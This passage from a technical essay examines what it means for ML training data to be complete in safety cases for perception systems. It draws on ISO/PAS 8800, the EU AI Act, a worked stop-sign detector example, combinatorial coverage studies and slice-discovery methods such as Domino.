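Safety analysis is supposed to catch such omissions. It is the longest part of the data clause, judging by ISO's table of contents. One of the techniques that Abbaspour and colleagues discuss is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group takes a statement of what should be the case and applies guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to it. They mention missing night-time pedestrians as something a HAZOP could find. A worksheet for the guideword "Less" might look like this:

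| Entry | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|
| Intention | The training data show pedestrians at night under every kind of street lighting in the ODD |
| Guideword | Less |
| Deviation | The data contain far fewer labelled pedestrians at night than the model needs |
| Possible causes | The recording cars mostly drove in office hours; labellers skipped figures they could barely see |
| Effect | The model misses people in dark clothing |
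| Requirement at risk | Detect pedestrians in all lighting conditions in the ODD |
| Countermeasures | Record more drives after dark; give labellers matching infrared images |
| New dataset requirement | At least 2,000 labelled pedestrians for each kind of street lighting, with labels checked against infrared |

A count of night-time images would reveal the first cause but not the second, in which the data set includes dark images but the people in them are unlabelled. The new requirement, however, is a minimum count over an attribute. Teams can use a hazard list in this way to decide which attributes to list and how large k should be.

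Abbaspour and colleagues cover three other techniques:

- **Fault tree analysis** starts from an accident and works back to its causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. The team must already know which accident to start from.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** works forwards from each thing that could go wrong in collecting or labelling the data. It can overlook failures that do harm only in combination.
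- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks for unsafe decisions in the larger system of people and machines, including the training process. It can find hazards such as a shift in the data that nobody was watching for, but it produces many scenarios and little help in ranking them.

None of these techniques can show that H contains every insufficiency. The engineers who build the data set usually write H too.

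### How laws and other standards word it

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act came close to demanding absolute completeness. Article 10(3) would have required the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The article did not qualify "complete", although a recital added "in view of the intended purpose". In the negotiations, the Council of the EU proposed adding "to the best extent possible", and the European Parliament wanted data to be as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The Act adopted in 2024 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose".

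The reference to purpose gives developers a standard for judging whether the data are complete, though they still have to turn a purpose into attributes and bins. "To the best extent possible" seems to be about effort. On a natural reading, a developer could comply despite a known gap in the data, however dangerous, if nobody could have filled it. Article 10(2) partly deals with this by requiring developers to identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, much as ISO/PAS 8800 does with insufficiencies and countermeasures.

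These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the Act obliges EU rule-makers to take its requirements into account when they regulate those sectors. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It appeared on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released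 a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI and took comments on it until 12 August.

The second issue of the concept paper defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, where "sufficiently" means as the data quality requirements specify. This is relative completeness again, with the parameters left to the applicant. Representativeness is a separate property. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that data are representative if developers sampled them according to the distribution prescribed for the input space. For completeness, they point to an objective that anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters. EASA sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, so they propose one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

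D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the target distribution and Q is the distribution in the data. They rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a car does 90% of its driving by day and the team collects equal numbers of day and night images, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), which counts as poor, but the equal split makes it easier to fill the night-time cells. Stefani and colleagues test representativeness first because, they argue, adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of completeness. This order seems backwards, because complete data stay complete when more are added, while adding samples to fill rare cells changes the distribution.

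UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, relies heavily on prompts, which are long lists of hazards, conditions and known mistakes for developers to consider in a safety case. Developers still make their own argument, but at least part of the list comes from outside their team. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning uses "completeness" mainly to mean that no values, records or labels are missing. A table of patients with every field filled in can be complete in that sense even if all the patients are men.

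### Complete for a question

Database theory has a stronger idea of relative completeness. Company databases nearly always lack something, yet they can answer some questions fully. Wenfei Fan and Floris Geerts worked out when this is so in *Relative Information Completeness* (2009). They assume that the company has some *master data*, such as a full list of its customers, and constraints that limit what the rest of the database can contain. A database D is complete for a question Q if

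Q(D′) = Q(D) for every D′ that contains D and satisfies the constraints.

Data are complete relative to a query if no permissible addition would change the answer. Suppose each employee can support at most ten customers and the database lists ten for a particular employee. The answer to "Which customers does this employee support?" is then final, even if other data are missing. If the database lists only nine, a tenth could still be added.

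For a safety case, the corresponding question would be whether the model meets its safety requirement, and the permissible additions would be any further data from the ODD. Data can cover a list without being complete for that question. Suppose the requirement is 95% accuracy at night, k is 100, and the model gets exactly 95 of 100 night-time images right. If the team adds one more image from the same cell and the model gets it wrong, accuracy falls to 94.1% and the model fails the requirement, although the data still cover the list. Data that cover the list are complete, in Fan and Geerts's sense, for the question of whether they cover it.

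We could conclude much more from coverage if the inputs in a cell were alike, so that a model that handled k of them could handle the rest. Software testers assume something like this when they divide inputs into equivalence classes and test a few members of each. The assumption failed badly for the rotated digits. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only pairs of attribute values that also appeared in the training data, and Cody and colleagues' classifier got 21% of those 6,848 right.

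## A worked example: data for a stop sign detector

Hawkins's January 2025 guide for BSI, the British standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to one ML component, from its safety requirements to its tests. The component finds road signs in video from the camera of a vehicle that will drive on British roads. Hawkins presents the guide as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. The guide includes a requirement for complete data but doesn't count the conditions the data would have to cover.

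### From safety requirements to data requirements

The main safety requirement, SR1, is to find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Hawkins combines it with the limits on false detections and position errors into one target for the model, MLR1, which is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and developers choose how high the score must be for the box to count. A low threshold catches more of the real signs (higher recall) but also lets in more false ones (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

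AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

A predicted box is correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose it finds the stop signs in 90% of frames with no false detections, but misses those in the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, yet it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Average precision cannot exceed the detector's highest recall, so this can happen with any target below 0.95. Hawkins says that developers must justify the target against all three safety requirements, but the guide doesn't include the calculation.

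The second target, MLR2, requires the same precision across six features of the environment:

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

Five data requirements follow from these two targets. To meet them, the developers in the example start with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads.

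| Requirement | What the data must be like | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance) | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | Argue that the camera used in Germany performs comparably and has the same resolution |
| DR2 (relevance) | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| DR3 (accuracy) | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Train the labellers and check a random sample of boxes |
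| DR4 (balance) | Equal numbers of samples for each sign in the British regulations of 2016 | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness) | Samples represent each viable combination of the six features | Examine how the features are distributed and add synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce |

The German origin of the images makes DR4 harder to meet than DR2. Removing foreign signs satisfies DR2, but it does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the class sizes, but DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign. Neither problem affects stop signs much, so both could be acceptable in a safety case limited to stop signs. A safety case for the full range of signs would need more data or a narrower requirement.

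The developers start with a neural network from an autonomous truck and train it further on the new images, which saves time and money. Hawkins argues that driving scenes look similar enough from both vehicles. But the truck's images also influenced the finished model, and DR1 to DR5 apply only to the new images.

### Counting the combinations

The six features have

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

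combinations. Hawkins describes completeness as a matter of whether the features are present in the samples "for all classes". With all 43 classes, the grid has 74,304 cells, which is more than the number of images. Even if no two images fell in the same cell, 52,000 images would leave 30% of the cells empty.

The shortage is just as bad for stop signs alone. If the classes were balanced, about 1,200 images would show stop signs, to cover 1,728 cells. The developers set aside a fifth of each class for internal testing, which leaves about 970 stop sign images for building the model.

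These figures are illustrative upper counts, because DR5 asks only for viable combinations and the developers later removed some classes and merged others. The guide does not list the viable combinations, and the total depends heavily on what the engineers rule out. For example, ruling out glare in the dark, in heavy rain and in thick fog would leave 918 combinations, or 39,474 with all 43 classes, which 52,000 images could in principle cover. But headlights can cause glare at night, and low sun sometimes shines through heavy rain, so excluding those combinations would make the data look more complete by ignoring real conditions.

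Pairwise coverage requires far fewer images. The six features have 183 pairs of values. Rain and fog alone account for 16 of these, and each image can show only one of those 16, so the team needs at least 16 images. About 20 well-chosen images would cover all 183 pairs.

| The data must include | Items to cover | Fewest images that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every feature | 21 | 4 |
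| Every pair of levels | 183 | About 20 |
| Every combination of the six features | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| Every combination for each of 43 classes | 74,304 | 74,304 |

The road sign example in AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, also has 43 classes but only 16,856 combinations. It divides three features into seven or eight levels each, while the BSI guide divides six features more coarsely. A dataset of 52,000 images would average three per combination in AMLAS and 0.7 in the BSI guide. But the number of pairs of values is almost the same, at 1,107 for AMLAS and 1,086 for the BSI guide, when class counts as a feature.

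The AMLAS list includes snow and time of day, which the BSI list lacks, but omits glare and damage, which the BSI list includes. AMLAS also treats rain and fog as alternatives, so a sign seen through both has no cell of its own. Hawkins led the work on both lists, and both are for classifying road signs.

### What the check on DR5 supports

DR5 is about combinations, but Hawkins describes a check on the distribution of features, which finds too few samples with high levels of rain. The guide's table for recording the distribution has columns only for the levels of rain, fog and glare, with dashes in place of counts.

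A distribution for each feature shows very little about combinations of features. The team could have 1,200 images of stop signs, with 300 at each level of rain, fog and glare, and 400 at each level of light, obscuration and damage, so that every feature is perfectly balanced. But if the features vary together, so that all the heavy rain comes with thick fog and so on, the images could occupy as few as six of the 1,728 cells. In the AMLAS example, a validator looks for specific empty cells, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020) also uses combinations of environmental features to find where a data set lacks images.

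The developers then make up the shortage with synthetic images. They simulate fog with simple mathematical models and use generative AI for rain and glare, checking a random sample of the AI's output. Clear weather without glare has only 27 combinations of light, obscuration and damage. Given one real photograph of each, these tools could add every level of rain, fog and glare to fill all 1,728 cells of the grid. The data would pass a count with one image per cell, but 98% of the images would be synthetic and all of them would show the same 27 scenes. A model might also learn a shortcut by relying on traces that the generator leaves in the images.

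Based on the validation in the guide, the developers could claim something like "The data include enough images at each level of the features we examined, and we used synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain images." To claim that the data meet DR5, they would still need a count for every cell, a list of excluded combinations with reasons, and a stated minimum. They should also count real and synthetic images separately, because a reviewer may accept a synthetic image of fog on a damaged sign but want real photographs of heavy rain at night.

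### Verification and the fog test

The verification data team adds images at the extremes of each feature's range. On the advice of experts, it also adds combinations that have been difficult for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The team alters existing images when it cannot obtain real ones. Targeting extremes and difficult combinations is a better use of a limited budget than spreading images evenly over the grid, although it depends on the experts knowing which combinations are hard.

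The experts expect fog to be especially difficult for this vehicle's camera. The team therefore uses haze as a stand-in for fog and applies DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find how much haze a model can withstand before it misses its performance target. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

MLR2 requires that precision in low, medium and high fog, so the result is only useful if someone relates the haze scale to those levels. The guide doesn't do this. As a rough illustration, suppose that a haze level of 0.5 removes half the contrast of the image. In real fog, the share of a sign's contrast that survives at distance d is about

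exp(−3d/V),

where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Half the contrast survives at 80 metres if the visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly thin fog. With a visibility of 100 metres, only 9% survives at 80 metres, and the car would have to come within about 23 metres of the sign to see it with half its contrast. On these assumptions the test would support SR1 in thin fog but not in thick fog.

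Hawkins wants evidence that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. This also requires measuring how well people do, which the guide does not report. If the model does not perform well enough, Hawkins suggests more data, a different design or a new agreement with the vehicle's safety engineers, such as requiring the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

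### Does coverage predict performance?

Filling 1,728 cells would be expensive, and worthwhile only if coverage is related to how well the model works. The experiment with rotated digits gave mixed results. Researchers at Virginia Tech, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions have run several more experiments.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for comparing two data sets. If S is the training data and T is the data from a new setting, it is

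SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|,

the share of t-way combinations in T that are missing from S. They applied it to models that decide whether a satellite image contains an aircraft, with images from southern and northern California. According to Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, one set had 21,151 images and the other 10,849. A model trained on the larger, southern set lost accuracy in the north, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none in the south.

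Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) give the details in their slides, *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. They took twelve measures of each image's colours, sorted each measure into three bins and paired every bin with the label "plane" or "no plane", which makes 72 pairs. The southern images covered 60 of these pairs and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern pairs (12%) were missing from the southern images, and one southern pair (2%) was missing from the northern images. The missing pairs all had the label "plane".

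So the measure correctly indicated the direction in which the model would transfer badly. But this was only one comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

The slides also describe a test of whether filling the gaps helps. The southern model was 93% accurate on northern images, against a target of 98%. The researchers added 146 northern images containing five-way combinations missing from the training data, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96%. Adding the same number of random images instead raised it to 95%. In a second version, with 157 images, the figures were 97% and 95%.

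Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers tested the model. When they moved the unusual images into the training set, they removed them from the test set. If the model would have got all 146 wrong, removing them would alone raise accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. That is enough to explain the advantage in the first version, but probably not all of it in the second. Using the same test set for both models would have avoided the problem.

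Cody and colleagues tried building a broader training set with the rotated digits. One network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were 99% accurate at 15 degrees. They then classified 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees:

| Training angles | Test images with all pairs covered | Accuracy on these | Test images with a missing pair | Accuracy on these |
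|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 28,663 | 75% | 1,337 | 30% |
| 0°, 15°, 30° | 29,768 | 85% | 232 | 23% |

Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%, which Cody and colleagues take as support for choosing training data by coverage. However, most of the gain cannot have come from covering missing pairs. If the first network had correctly classified all 1,337 images with a missing pair, its overall accuracy would have risen by only three points. The second network also had a third more training images, and one of its training angles appeared in the test. These differences, rather than coverage, could explain much of the improvement.

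They had less success retraining a network with only the images that contained missing pairs, which produced no improvement at 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Selecting images more loosely, from regions of the data where missing pairs were common, did help. Cody and colleagues suggest that training on edge cases may not improve average accuracy, and that a test on edge cases might give a different result. After adding heavy rain images, a team building the stop sign detector should therefore test it separately in heavy rain and check that it hasn't become worse in ordinary weather.

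The number of images in each cell matters too. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one appearance of a combination can reveal a fault in ordinary software, but may be too little to influence a model that learns from repetition. They measured how often combinations appeared in one open data set and trained several classical ML algorithms on more and less skewed versions. Skew sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of which features matter to a model did not predict the effect, and more data did not always remove it. This was a pilot study, but it gives a reason to distrust a reading of DR5 in which one image fills a cell. (How many test images a cell needs is a separate question, which depends on the failure rate that the safety case has to support.)

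More recent work looks at the assumption behind pairwise coverage, that a model's decisions mostly depend on a few features at a time. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning*, Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) used four data sets of tabular records, such as people's incomes and credit histories. They trained a neural network to compress each record into four to seven numbers. They then generated artificial records that covered the t-way combinations of those numbers, and trained four kinds of classifier on them. In 11 of the 16 cases, accuracy was within 5% of the same classifier's accuracy when trained on real data. On the income data, logistic regression reached 80% accuracy when trained on 64 artificial records and 83% when trained on 39,073 real ones.

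The network that generated the 64 records had learnt from all the real training records, so the result does not show that 64 well-chosen records are enough. The baseline is also high, because a model that always predicted the lower income bracket would be right about 76% of the time. The reported results use whichever value of t from 2 to 5 performed best. The study offers some support for the few-features assumption in tables, but camera images are a much harder case.

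The choice of attributes may matter more than the measure of coverage. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that coverage measures work well on some data sets and poorly on others. Across six open data sets, coverage was better at distinguishing correctly classified data from misclassified data when a model had first learnt a representation that pushes the classes apart. A safety engineer would find that representation hard to use, because its coordinates are unnamed numbers that can't be turned into instructions for a camera crew collecting more data.

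Lanus, Lee and Freeman described a more practical approach in slides from May 2024. Using RarePlanes, another set of aircraft images, they withheld values of one named attribute at a time from the training data and tested whether the model did worse on images with those values. For a combined score of precision and recall, the effect was clear for the type of landscape (p = 0.0002) and the hour of day (p = 0.0012), but not for the camera's angle (p = 0.37). These p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the drop in performance.

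The stop sign team could do the same by training a detector without damaged signs and testing it on them. If it did as well as before, the team might drop damage from the list, which would reduce the grid from 1,728 cells to 576. But the test would have to include damaged signs in fog, rain and darkness, because damage might make no difference on a clear day but cause the detector to miss a sign in poor visibility.

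## The circularity of checking data against a list its own engineers wrote

A team can find out whether damage to signs matters by leaving damaged signs out of the training data, but only because damage is on its list. It has no such test for a feature that nobody thought of. To argue from coverage of a list to complete data, the team needs a second premise:

1. The data cover list L.
2. L contains every attribute that affects safety.
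3. Therefore the data are complete enough.

Data validation tests only the first premise. Suppose an attribute affects safety but is missing from L. The validators sort images into cells by the attributes in L, so the counts are the same whether the images show many values of the missing attribute or only one. Passing the check is therefore no evidence for the second premise. If anything, it is slight evidence against it, because omitting an attribute can only make the list easier to cover.

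The second premise rests on the judgement of the engineers who wrote L. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate justification of the data requirements, so a safety case that follows AMLAS doesn't have to argue in a circle. But that justification may consist largely of expert review, which supports the second premise only to the extent that the reviewers know something the engineers who wrote L did not.

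### A relative claim, a circular argument and a shared blind spot

A claim of coverage is always relative to the list its engineers wrote, which is harmless if the safety case makes this explicit. "The data include at least 50 images for every combination of light, weather and occlusion on our list" is true or false regardless of what the list omits. The claim becomes misleading when someone later shortens it to "the data are complete".

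The argument becomes circular when engineers defend the completeness of L with results that depend on L. They might say that validation found no gaps in the data, or that the detector met its target in every cell. Neither result is independent evidence that L is complete, because L determined which gaps the validators could find and which cells the testers scored.

A team can avoid circular reasoning and still have the same gap in all its evidence. If the training data, the verification data and the safety analysis all draw on L, a condition missing from L will be missing from all three. Suppose three groups, each working alone, have a 10% chance of overlooking a certain condition. If their oversights are independent, all three will overlook it in one case in 1,000. If they all work from the same list, and that list has a 10% chance of omitting the condition, all three will overlook it in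 one case in ten, although the safety case would still present three pieces of evidence.

A shared blind spot is the hardest of these problems to deal with, because nothing in the documents reveals it. Rewording fixes an overstated claim, and a reviewer can spot a circular argument by reading it.

### Two teams and one data set

Suppose two competent teams assess the same 2,400 images of stop signs for the same detector and ODD. Team A is made up of camera specialists, and Team B of people who have worked on road maintenance. Both require at least 50 images in each cell.

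| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Light (day, night); weather (dry, rain, fog); part of the sign hidden (no, yes) | Light (day, night); support (fixed post, held by a road worker); road (town, country) |
| Cells | 12 | 8 |
| Emptiest cell | Partly hidden sign, at night, in fog: 60 images | Hand-held sign, at night, in the country: 0 images |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Neither team has made a mistake, because the data cover Team A's list but not Team B's. The teams disagree only if Team A also claims that its list contains everything that affects safety.

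Testing the detector on hand-held signs might settle that disagreement, but counting will not. If the detector finds 96% of signs on posts and 60% of those in people's hands, Team A has passed data with a dangerous gap. If it finds 96% of both, Team B would have paid for night-time photographs of road workers that the detector did not need. The test requires images that Team A's list gave nobody a reason to collect.

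Merging the two teams' lists would give 48 cells, but the merged list would still omit anything neither team thought of, such as a stop sign printed on an advertisement. Statisticians can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how much both have missed, but only if the two teams' oversights are independent. Real lists also differ, as the AMLAS and BSI lists for road signs do over snow and glare.

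### When a model supplies the tags

Even the first premise can depend on unchecked labels. Few image collections come with labels for weather, clothing or age, and adding them by hand is expensive, so developers may have another model do it. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to tag pedestrians in two sets of road images and one of railway images. They then checked 60 images by hand for each attribute.

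In the railway images, only 42% of the people CLIP tagged as young were actually young, compared with 69% and 56% in the two sets of road images. A team that needed 100 images of young people near railway lines, and stopped when CLIP had tagged 100, could expect to have 42. CLIP also missed many people in brightly coloured clothes, recognising only 23% of them in one set of road images, so counting its tags would make that cell look emptier than it was.

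Wrong tags also distort test results. If a share p of the images tagged "young" really show young people, the error rate that testers observe is

e(tagged young) = p × e(young) + (1 − p) × e(others).

Suppose that a detector misses 30% of young people and 10% of others. With p = 0.42, testers would observe an error rate of 18.4%, so the detector would pass a 20% limit even though its error rate for young people is ten points above that limit.

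Testers who know p for each tag can correct for this, provided that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their experiments that the mistakes were sometimes related. Darkness and occlusion, for example, can make the same person hard for both models.

They also tried the correction on portraits of celebrities, where people had already labelled the attributes. CLIP tagged 7,393 images as women in hats, although the dataset contained only 2,947. The model under test failed to recognise a person in 38% of the tagged images but in 69% of the true ones, often because it classified the picture as an "artifact". The correction raised the estimated failure rate from 38% to 61%. For people in hats without beards, it overestimated the rate at 69%, when the true rate was 51%. An overestimate is the safer error, but a team that relies on automatic tags should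 at least report how often the tags are right.

### Bringing in knowledge from outside the team

A team can use an existing list instead of writing its own. ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODD of an automated driving system, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Using it helps a team include conditions it might otherwise forget. But the standard covers what a vehicle may encounter, and a detector may be sensitive to details that no general taxonomy of roads and weather would include. If all manufacturers adopt the same taxonomy, they will also share its omissions.

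Accident records include events whether or not anyone had anticipated them. But most of the records involve human drivers, who may have no difficulty with a scene that a neural network fails on. Police forms also have fixed fields, so what gets recorded depends partly on another list that someone wrote in advance.

AMLAS relies on a separate verification team, which keeps its data secret from the developers. But both teams can still work from the same list, and AMLAS has validators check all three data sets against data requirements that come from the same ML safety requirements. The verification team would be more independent if it wrote its own list before reading the developers'. Even then, engineers with similar training and experience are likely to overlook some of the same things.

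Hazard analysis makes people think about causes and consequences as well as conditions, and it can extend the list. In the earlier HAZOP example, asking what would happen with "less" data on night-time pedestrians led the analysts to consider people in dark clothing. But they could apply that guideword only because someone had already written a statement about pedestrians at night. Their work also produces another list, which is taken as given in the safety case unless someone argues for it separately.

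Field monitoring doesn't require engineers to predict what vehicles will encounter. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers identify wrong predictions by vehicles in use, have the recordings relabelled, retrain the model and release it again. By their account, Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and Waymo was using a "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. At that scale, vehicles will encounter many things that no engineer listed.

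Monitoring starts only after release, so the first example of an unlisted condition could be a crash. A vehicle that misses a stop sign and crosses an empty junction may also leave no evidence of the error, unless a driver brakes or a map shows that a sign should be there. If another model does the flagging, it can have blind spots too. Monitoring is a good reason to expect the list to improve, but it can't justify the list that the first release depends on.

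### Starting from the errors

Developers can also start with the images a model got wrong and look for something they have in common, a method called slice discovery. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic, such as photographs taken at night. The aim is to find slices on which the model performs badly without developers having to name the characteristics in advance.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built one of the best-known methods. It has three steps:

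1. Use a model such as CLIP to turn every image into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that images with similar content have similar vectors.
2. Cluster the vectors, taking into account both the correct labels and the model's predictions, so that images in a cluster tend to share a kind of error as well as a kind of content.
3. Find the words whose vectors lie closest to each cluster, and offer them as its description.

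The researchers tested Domino on models with known weaknesses, which they created by making a group rare in the training data, mislabeling many of its examples or correlating a feature with the answer. They kept a model only if it was at least ten percentage points less accurate on the chosen group. Across 1,235 such tests, which included medical images and brain recordings, Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It named the group exactly in 35% of the tests.

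These results show how often the method finds a failure that researchers already knew about, but not how many of the slices it reports are real. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty. A trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and finding those instead would not count as a success. They therefore added simulated models whose remaining errors fell at random.

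Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could learn something true from the slices. They took a model that recognises objects in photographs and collected 20 slices from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot and 20 random sets of misclassified images. Fifteen computer science students each saw the top 20 images from 12 of these sets and wrote down what kind of image they thought the model had trouble with. The researchers then gathered new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those images than on images of the object in general.

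| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Its 73% is encouraging, but about a quarter of its testable hypotheses were still wrong. The percentages also leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers could not find 15 matching images for each. A safety engineer may care most about such rare groups.

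Slices that looked convincing were no more likely to be real. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select errors so strongly that they give a misleading picture of the group. For example, a slice may contain 20 misclassified photographs of skis on snow even though the model does well on most such photographs. The students also disagreed about what the slices meant, and all three people who saw a slice gave it the same meaning in only 25% of cases.

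In a safety case, a discovered slice is a hypothesis, and the team has to collect new images of the supposed weakness before acting on or dismissing it.

### What recent searches have found

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared searches with and without a list on the celebrity portraits. They measured how much the worst slice from each of three list-free methods, including Domino, overlapped with each of the five worst slices from a search of the human-labelled attributes. The overlap (images in both slices divided by images in either) was only 0.11 to 0.32. They think the list-free methods may have found weaknesses outside the ODD description. Low overlap can also mean that a slice mixes several unrelated failures. Domino's worst slice contained 64% of all the images in which the model missed a person, which is probably too many to have a single cause.

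Some researchers keep the list but have a model write it. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used GPT to propose attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every image. It searched all combinations of three attributes for ones on which a detector did much worse than average. On a standard set of street images, it reported between 2,014 and 4,808 such combinations for each of four detectors. These can't all be separate faults, because a single weakness with distant cars would appear in every combination that contains many distant cars. A combination could also qualify with as few as ten examples, so some will have looked bad by chance.

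The four detectors had similar weaknesses, which is a more useful result for safety cases. The worst tenth of combinations for each detector overlapped by 86% on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the inherent difficulty of the task. If detectors fail in the same places, a verification team that looks for unlisted conditions by running a second detector and examining the disagreements will miss many of the worst cases.

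Some failures are also hard to express as a list of tags. In *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write possible weaknesses as phrases. A second model scored how well each object fitted each phrase, and the researchers kept a phrase only if errors became more common as the score rose. The weaknesses they confirmed included dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close. An engineer could add "dumpster" and "truck" to an attribute list, but no combination of the two tags means that one looks like the other.

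They tested their method against 21 weaknesses that three computer vision researchers had identified by studying the errors of several models, and used a language model to judge matches. The method produced 102 phrases, of which 74% matched something on the researchers' list, and it recovered 90% of the list. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and it recovered 71% of the list.

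This benchmark has the same circularity. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the researchers' categories, so there were no other errors to find. The 90% is therefore a share of the failures that three experts had listed, and the share of all failures is unknown.

Retraining a model to fix its weakness on a slice gives better evidence that the slice is real. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person, one of the weaknesses they had found. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, while ordinary retraining on all bicycle images raised it only to 28.6%. The two versions used different training methods, so the choice of slice may not account for the whole difference.

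*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and base their final answer on them. Its method groups errors into slices by the concepts involved. On four benchmarks with planted weaknesses, an average of 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to the planted group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. This measure ignores the other slices a method reports, so it does not show how many are false alarms.

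The method also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model that added two handwritten digits often read a 3 on the right as a 2. Another model mistook some land birds for water birds after wrongly classifying them as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in its data were water birds. Konforti and colleagues could judge these discoveries only by inspecting examples, because they had no list of true answers. The method also depends on how complete the concept labels are, since it can find an unexpected combination of listed concepts but would have no name for a concept that the labellers left out.

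*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes evaluating slices by how closely their images belong together. This measure requires no predefined list of slices, so it can score a discovery that nobody expected. The students' results are a reason for caution, though, because slices whose images fitted a single description were no more likely to reveal a real weakness.

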